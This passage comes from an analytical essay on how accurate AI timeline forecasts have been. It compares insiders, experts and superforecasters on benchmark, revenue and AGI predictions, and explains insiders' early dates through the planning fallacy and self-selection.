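The table would be a weak guide even if its claims were a random sample. With two successes in 12, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2 to 48 percent. The claims are also not independent, since Simon, Musk and Altman each made more than one. Larger collections can have the same problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the AI forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

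Bombs and cars may not belong in a reference class with AGI. A bomb depends on a few physical constants, and nobody disputes whether one has exploded. A driverless car has to be safe around the public before it is useful, whereas AGI could exist inside a company before anyone else sees it. AI can also help write the code for its successor, an advantage the bomb projects did not have.

However, the people making these claims were all estimating the remaining work on something nobody had ever finished, and builders of ordinary things run late too. The mixed reference class is therefore more useful for judging an insider's predicted date than for judging whether today's AI methods are enough. Symbolic AI and Cyc are closer comparisons for the methods, but they are only two cases, and both relied on handwritten rules.

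### What a fair sample would need

Researchers would have to decide which statements to include before checking how any of them turned out. They might take every dated forecast by the heads of leading laboratories in speeches, annual reports and testimony over several decades, including forecasts for projects later quietly abandoned. They would also have to fix each target and the allowed error in advance.

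Vague statements would need a separate count, because leaving them out would hide a common way people avoid being proved wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* lists imprecise wording first among the reasons past long-range forecasts are so hard to learn from.

Mullins's study came closer to a fair sample than any list of famous cases. It took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents that its funder had selected, and determined the outcomes of 435. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 percent. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the low score may reflect that study more than experts in general.

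Other samples give very different success rates. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Success rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of forecasts and the scoring rule.

Mullins found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, and so did Fye and colleagues. In the table, ten of the 12 claims were late, probably in part because famous failures are over-represented. But many of the forecasts Mullins checked came from analysts at governments and the United Nations, who were not predicting when they would finish their own projects, so builders may also be more prone to naming early dates.

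A larger sample would narrow the range of plausible success rates. If 17 of 100 randomly chosen claims succeeded, about the same share as in the table, the true rate would probably lie between 10 and 26 percent. To find out whether builders are more optimistic than other people, researchers would also need to pair each insider's forecast with an outsider's forecast of the same target from about the same time.

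## How insiders' AI forecasts have scored against outsiders'

Since 2012, several researchers have compared experts' forecasts about AI with other people's. Many of these experts are professors or policy researchers who don't build the leading models, so they are not insiders in the sense used here. The people furthest from the AI companies have recently made the largest errors in forecasting AI test scores and revenue, mostly by expecting too little. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much harder to score, and those that have clearly failed so far predicted it too early.

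### A comparison based on the wrong column

In the best-known comparison, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could not distinguish experts' predictions from amateurs'. They examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. They classed 62 of those 95 as expert predictions and attributed the other 33 to journalists, writers and other amateurs. In both groups, over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away (21 of the 62 and 13 of the 33). The 15 predictions in the database that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

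Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. They argued that people forecast grind fairly well, but that a date based on grind is only useful if the forecaster has shown that no insight is missing. Many predictions based on the growth of computing power gave a date without defending this sufficiency claim.

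Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. As a result, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. I. J. Good counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

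Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Everyone else | 13 percent | 50 percent |

The finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions therefore does not hold. AGI researchers were far more optimistic than everyone else, including other AI researchers, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

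Other findings still hold because they didn't depend on the misread column. Predictions often differed by 50 years, and forecasters tended to put AI a couple of decades away. The data also gave little support to the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

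Neither version of the analysis measured which group was more accurate. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away could still turn out to be right, since that range runs to 2035.

### Forecasts from 2016 and 2022

Researchers can measure the accuracy of forecasts about smaller steps with earlier dates. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results six years later and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

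Outsiders did less well in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Open Philanthropy found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard problem sets that developers use to test AI models. But they overestimated other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

A larger tournament in 2022 compared experts with superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the first 38 questions with known answers, four of which were about AI's results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results of those four a 9.7 percent probability, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching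 gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

The experts' probability was two to four times as high as the outsiders' on each of the four questions, which gives a likelihood ratio of the same size in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios together would be wrong, because the same burst of progress drove all the results.

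Experts in other fields were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields than other people do, so their forecasts score well when the field speeds up and badly when it stalls.

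### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
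|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming problems | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
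| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. His time horizon forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track. Only his revenue forecast, that the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of the year, may have been too optimistic.

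He gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles in a given period, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who expects it to gain two points each time will predict 12 percent instead of 20.

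The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, it came 21 months after the survey, for a slip factor of about 0.06. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

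Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they had forecast. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code fits the rule if he meant the code for Anthropic's products.

That rule probably understates how late the leaders' forecasts run. A six-month forecast that comes true within an 18-month period can have a slip factor of at most 18 ÷ 6 = 3, which is also the top of Todd's range. A forecast that will eventually take five years is merely overdue when the period ends. The rule is also of little use for forecasts several years ahead, which include most AGI dates.

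Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he describes himself as more bullish than most forecasters. In March 2025, he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his results support his earlier position. He reports his misses, and most of the numbers come from public benchmarks and company revenue, which makes them easy to check. But another group of forecasters did much better on FrontierMath.

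### The optimists who got the benchmarks right

Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI checked their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

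| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
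| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one slightly too high and two clearly too low. Later respondents had an easier task, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

The revenue forecast was far too low, and the partly outdated starting value explains only some of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 percent did.

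### The expert panel, and the employees

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a more systematic comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it asks the same people for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the 339 experts' forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

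The panel's early forecasts about mathematics already look too slow. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question about Millennium Prize problems to 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, the probability for the first year was

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percent

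The apparent solution of September 2026 came about a year after the survey. The median expert probably considered a solution that early unlikely, but even if it is correct, it would not prove the forecast of 60 percent by 2040 wrong.

People who work at AI companies were not unusually optimistic. Twenty of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Only 32 of the institute's 408 comparisons between computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Similarly, Tetlock (2026) reports that the median AI company employee and the median academic economist both expected annual economic growth of 2.5 percent. The leaders' public statements are therefore a poor guide to what insiders in general believe, as Simon's and Minsky's were in the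 1960s.

The panel has since raised its forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between the summer of 2025 and April and May 2026, experts raised their forecast of AI's effect on society in 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39.

In the same 2026 round, the panel forecast how long METR's 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

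The panel also gave dates for AGI, which it defined as a system that people can buy, that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and that costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News stories could easily report 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the overall probability by then is roughly

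0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent

This is far later than the dates from Altman and Anthropic, even though the definition does not require physical work.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The authors of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt compressed for his checkpoints, have published several reviews of their own accuracy. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, so the scenario is partly the work of a former insider. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they said that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Todd cites their estimate that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That corresponds to a slip factor between

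1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 and 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4

The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought the speed-up from AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that is so good at research that a company would rather lose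 its human researchers than its AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent.

The *AI 2027* scenario scores much worse against data from everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

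The two grades measure different things, and AI could be speeding up research considerably even if it can't yet finish long projects alone. But the five-month lead is much less certain than the scenario's error on revenue, because it relies on METR's speed-up estimate, which has a wide range, and partly on a guess.

### Musk's AGI dates

Insiders' clearest misses are about AGI itself. In December 2024, Musk, who led the AI company xAI, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and that it might surpass all humans combined by 2027 or 2028. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the first date as missed. The slip factor is about 1.8 (21 months ÷ 12 months) if the models of September 2026 meet his description, and already at least 2 if they don't.

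A single miss of that size would fit Todd's rule, but Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). Anyone who does this will eventually be right. Suppose someone predicts AGI within a year every January for five years, and it arrives at the end of the fifth. The last forecast is correct, but the five slip factors are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which average 3, so scoring only the last forecast would hide four misses.

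AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its list is not a fair sample of insiders' forecasts. It also counts Altman's statement that agents might join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, although programmers began using agents that way at the end of the year.

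Failed AGI dates are also a biased sample because earlier dates can be proved wrong sooner. A forecast of AGI in 2025 can fail in 2025, but a forecast of AGI in 2050 can fail before 2050 only if everyone agrees that AGI has already arrived. So for now, a list of clearly failed dates will contain mostly optimists, even if the sceptics' dates are just as inaccurate.

### Do benchmarks and revenue say much about AGI dates?

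Forecasters who expected AGI late often expected the steps towards it to come late too, and they were wrong about many of those steps. Their errors covered useful work, such as solving open mathematics problems, as well as artificial tests. Revenue is also hard to dismiss as evidence, because it reflects what customers will pay for. Some prominent forecasters have changed their dates, though many sceptics remain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

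The other answer is that accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence of accuracy about AGI. In Epoch AI's check, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks. Benchmark problems are also tidier than most real research. Todd found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, despite its rapid progress on tests.

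How much AI progress should change a late AGI forecast depends on why the forecast is late. The researchers who expected AI to need 30 years for a major mathematics problem were wrong about how quickly its abilities would grow, so they have a strong reason to bring their AGI dates forward. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has a late date because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to automating the economy. He would expect high scores about as much as a more optimistic forecaster would, so they are little evidence against his view. Unexpectedly high revenue is somewhat stronger evidence against it.

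In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). Rapid progress since then doesn't settle whether they were right, because much of it came from new kinds of training.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The recent scores support the optimists much more on direction than on speed or extent. Forecasters who agree on the direction still disagree about the date. In a discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 percent, and his median date for full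 automation was 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that should be easier to compare. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store.

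## Why sincere insiders tend to be early: planning fallacy and self-selection

Builders who forecast their own projects have usually been too early, and many of them seem to have believed what they said. Sincere builders could be early for two reasons. People underestimate how long their own work will take, and people who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it.

### The inside view

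In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, about four times as long as its members had predicted.

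Fox himself had estimated around two years. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast. Kahneman calls this kind of forecast the inside view, in which the forecaster lists the steps of the particular project and adds up the time they should take. In the outside view, the forecaster looks at how long a reference class of similar projects took. Fox took the outside view in his second answer, though Kahneman admits that the answer's accuracy was a fluke.

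Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why the inside view produces dates that are too early. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, so planners leave it out, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems each have a 10 percent chance of delaying a project, the chance of avoiding them all is

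0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

A plan that assumes none of these setbacks will happen is therefore late about two-thirds of the time. Adding extra time rarely fixes this, because people start from the original estimate and adjust it too little. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and noted that it often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. An insider with nothing to gain from an early date could therefore still make this mistake.

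The outside view needs similar cases, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions had almost none. One of their examples was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia, and the date of AGI is a similar question. They suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of absolute costs, because projects in very different technologies all have human planners. The slip factor does the same for time, so we can compare a bomb project with a chess program.

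### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who had nearly finished their honours theses. Each student gave three dates for handing in the thesis: a best estimate, one if everything went as well as it possibly could, and one if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

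| Forecast | Average forecast | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8 percent |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7 percent |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7 percent |

The students took 55.5 days on average, compared with their average best estimate of 33.9 days, which gives a slip factor of about 1.6. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. The true average delay was longer, because these figures leave out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later.

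The forecasts were still informative. Students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Similarly, insiders' dates may help predict which of several goals will come first, even if all the dates are too early.

The students probably believed the dates they gave and weren't just stating hopes. In a second study, of 104 students, the researchers told some of them in advance that they would check the forecasts, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74 percent certain of finishing their academic projects by the date they gave, but they finished 37 percent of them on time.

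### Why people set aside their own delays

In a third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 3 percent about possible future problems, and 1 percent about past problems. The students could remember earlier delays when asked, but they blamed temporary causes specific to that project more than they did when explaining a friend's delay.

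Musk gave a similar explanation when he blamed Tesla's missed cross-country drive on production problems. He may well have been right, but every late project has some particular cause, and a planner who treats each cause as an exception won't learn to expect delays.

Reminding people of their past delays is not enough to correct this. In a fourth study, students had one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those who first described how they had handled similar work forecast 5.3 days on average and took 6.3. The bias disappeared only in a group who also had to describe a plausible way they would finish as close to the deadline as they usually did, and who forecast 7.0 days and took 7.0.

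Even so, the students in that group missed their own dates by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as students with no reminder. Some of their predictions were now too late instead of too early. Multiplying an insider's date by a typical slip factor can likewise correct the average of many forecasts, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a particular insider will be late.

The last study compared the students doing the exercise with observers, who read about them and forecast when they would finish. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the students predicted 5.5, while the actual average was 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students. But the observers were no more accurate, because their forecasts were too long. Many of them had read that the student usually finished close to the deadline, and this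 time most students finished sooner.

An outside view based on past progress gives dates that are too late when progress speeds up. This may be why some superforecasters expected too little from AI in 2025 and 2026.

### Large projects

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who taught at Oxford. Only 8.5 percent of projects kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits, according to Flyvbjerg's *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations*. Cost overruns vary by type of project. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that dams cost 1.96 times their estimate on average, railways 1.40 times and roads 1.24 times.

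Average cost overruns can mislead because a few very large overruns account for much of the total. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,677 IT projects. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost almost exactly what its planners expected, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The worst case was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

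In another figure from Flyvbjerg's research, 18 percent of IT projects go more than 50 percent over budget, and those projects average an overrun of 447 percent, as strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports. Their contribution to the overall average is

0.18 × 447 ≈ 80 percentage points

That is as large as the average overrun in the 2022 study. Doubling every estimate would be too pessimistic for most IT projects and far too optimistic for the worst ones. A forecast based on an insider's date should therefore include a long range of later dates, not just a single correction.

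These figures are for costs, but schedules show a similar pattern. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues cite a study of 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. In their own data, schedule overruns also included more extreme cases than a bell curve would predict. Neither their cost nor their schedule figures include abandoned projects, so the true record is worse.

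Flyvbjerg thinks planners of very large projects often misstate their estimates deliberately to win approval, so not all the error in his data is honest. But leaders who expect honest optimism can correct for it. NASA's engineers first estimated that the Apollo programme would cost $10 billion. NASA's leaders objected that this assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised the figure to $13 billion. The leaders then raised it to $20 billion.

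### Projects that need a discovery

The planning fallacy explains why insiders miss dates, but it gives no reason to think their methods are wrong. A dam that opens five years late can still work, and at least 33 of the 37 students did finish their theses.

People planning a thesis or a dam know roughly what steps they have to take. If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made, the delay could be much longer than Flyvbjerg's data suggest. Suppose engineers expect a project to take four years and it takes eight. The slip factor is 2, the same as for the average project in the study of 106 software projects. If the engineers can't start until researchers make a discovery, and the chance of making it is 10 percent each year, the average wait is ten years. The project then takes 18 years on average, and the slip factor is 4.5. The chance that researchers still won't have made the discovery after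 ten years is 35 percent.

Overruns on ordinary projects are still useful as a minimum. In 2004, a Swedish official needed to know the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power stations, and no other country had carried out such a programme. The official proposed using the overruns on roads, railways, bridges and tunnels as a floor and assuming that the real risk was higher, according to *The Uniqueness Trap* by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues.

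They also warn against accepting that a project is unique. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate on a ten-point scale how much they considered their project too unusual to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. For all 59 projects with a score of seven or more, they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a standard warehouse system ten out of ten because nobody had installed it in the Czech Republic before, although the company had installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

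AGI is much more plausibly unique than a Czech warehouse. But much of the work towards it has precedents, including building data centres, training larger models and turning research into products, and insiders could check their schedules for these parts against past cases. Unlike a half-built dam, which doesn't help builders finish it, AI models might also speed up discoveries about AI.

### Optimists choose the field

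Insiders might expect AGI too early even if none of them committed the planning fallacy. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, starts from the idea that people's views on AI depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and people in the field who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI.

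A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a large group of people all have the same information about AI. Their estimates of the time until AGI follow a bell curve with an average of 25 years and a standard deviation of 10 years. Everyone whose estimate is below 15 years goes to work on AGI, which is about 16 percent of the group. Their average estimate is

25 − 10 × (0.242 ÷ 0.159) ≈ 10 years

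Here 0.159 is the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation below the average, and 0.242 is the height of the standard curve at that point. The people who did not join expect AGI in about 28 years on average. The joiners therefore expect it 18 years sooner, even though they know nothing extra. Most of this gap comes from the joiners, whose average is 15 years below that of the whole group, while the others' average is only 3 years above it.

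Real forecasts differ by a similar amount. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public predictions made since 2000 and found these medians for human-level AI:

| Group | Median date |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

AGI researchers were thus 18 years more optimistic than other AI researchers. The model shows that self-selection alone could produce a gap of that size, though the exact match is a coincidence. The samples were small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and 12 people in the other two groups. AI Impacts also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers, which is some evidence against a large selection effect.

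Expertise could explain the gap equally well. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, points out that AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see something others have not noticed yet, or they may be underestimating how long their own project will take, as people usually do. She considers what spread of predictions each explanation would produce and concludes that expertise, the planning fallacy and self-selection all roughly fit the data, though she finds it hard to imagine that self-selection played no part.

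Progress since 2015 has made 2033 look more plausible than 2051. This supports the expertise explanation less than it seems to, because a group selected for expecting AGI early will be right whenever AGI does come early, whatever its members know. The evidence for expertise would be stronger if AGI researchers had also predicted particular steps along the way more accurately than other AI researchers.

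Self-selection affects sufficiency claims as well as dates, but it can't easily explain why someone changes their mind after joining. In the model, every joiner expects AGI within 15 years, so a forecaster learns nothing new when one of them says so. If one of them shortens their estimate from ten years to five after seeing an unreleased AI system, that change may reflect real information.

### Who speaks, who gets quoted and who leaves

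The public hears from only some insiders, which adds another selection effect. Grace found that people who volunteer predictions in public give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. If only the more optimistic half of the joiners in the model spoke in public, and nobody exaggerated, the average public forecast would still be about six years, compared with 25 for the whole group.

Journalists and conference organisers may add to the effect, because they prefer confident speakers. Flyvbjerg cites evidence that the experts most in demand are the most overconfident. He also describes an experiment in which people made to feel powerful were more likely to underestimate how long a task would take. Both findings are relevant to the heads of AI companies, who are powerful and in demand.

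On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI company employees made forecasts much like those of the other experts and unlike those of their companies' leaders. This suggests that self-selection in who speaks now matters more than self-selection in who joins the companies. But the panel included too few employees to rule out a moderate difference between them and the other experts.

Agreement within a company also grows when researchers who doubt its methods leave, even though nobody has learned anything new. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, and Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. Both have argued that larger versions of today's models will not be enough. But Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, expects rapid progress sooner than most people who stayed in the field, so departures don't only remove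 sceptics.

### Insiders who expect more discoveries

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI because they lack an understanding of the physical world. He often compares their training text with what a young child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, which comes to

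16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest models, but the child also learns how objects move and what happens when they fall. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in a physical environment.

Sutskever did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's main strategy. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. They can excel at programming competitions, but when asked to fix a bug, they may introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within five to 20 years.

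This dissent deserves weight because LeCun and Sutskever helped develop the methods they now consider insufficient, and self-selection should have made such people rare. But each now runs or has founded a company whose strategy depends on his being right. The agents of 2026 also count against the broadest version of their view, since they became useful without any of the breakthroughs many researchers had thought necessary. LeCun's argument is most convincing for physical work, where AI is still much weaker.

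Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about part of this in late 2025, when he concluded that coding agents could do more than he had thought, even though they still could not keep learning on the job. That does not mean he decided AGI is possible without continual learning.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicts an early date for AGI but doubts that existing methods are enough. In December 2025, he said that AGI would probably need one or two more major breakthroughs as well as scaling. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (October 2026) reported that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. Like Bhabha on fusion in 1955, Hassabis is forecasting that people will find what is missing, so he supports only the weak reading of the claim that the path is known.

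Hassabis's target is also demanding. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 must work out general relativity by itself (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Hassabis has nevertheless moved his forecast earlier. In April 2026, he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (2026). In October, he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts, so the size of the change is uncertain.

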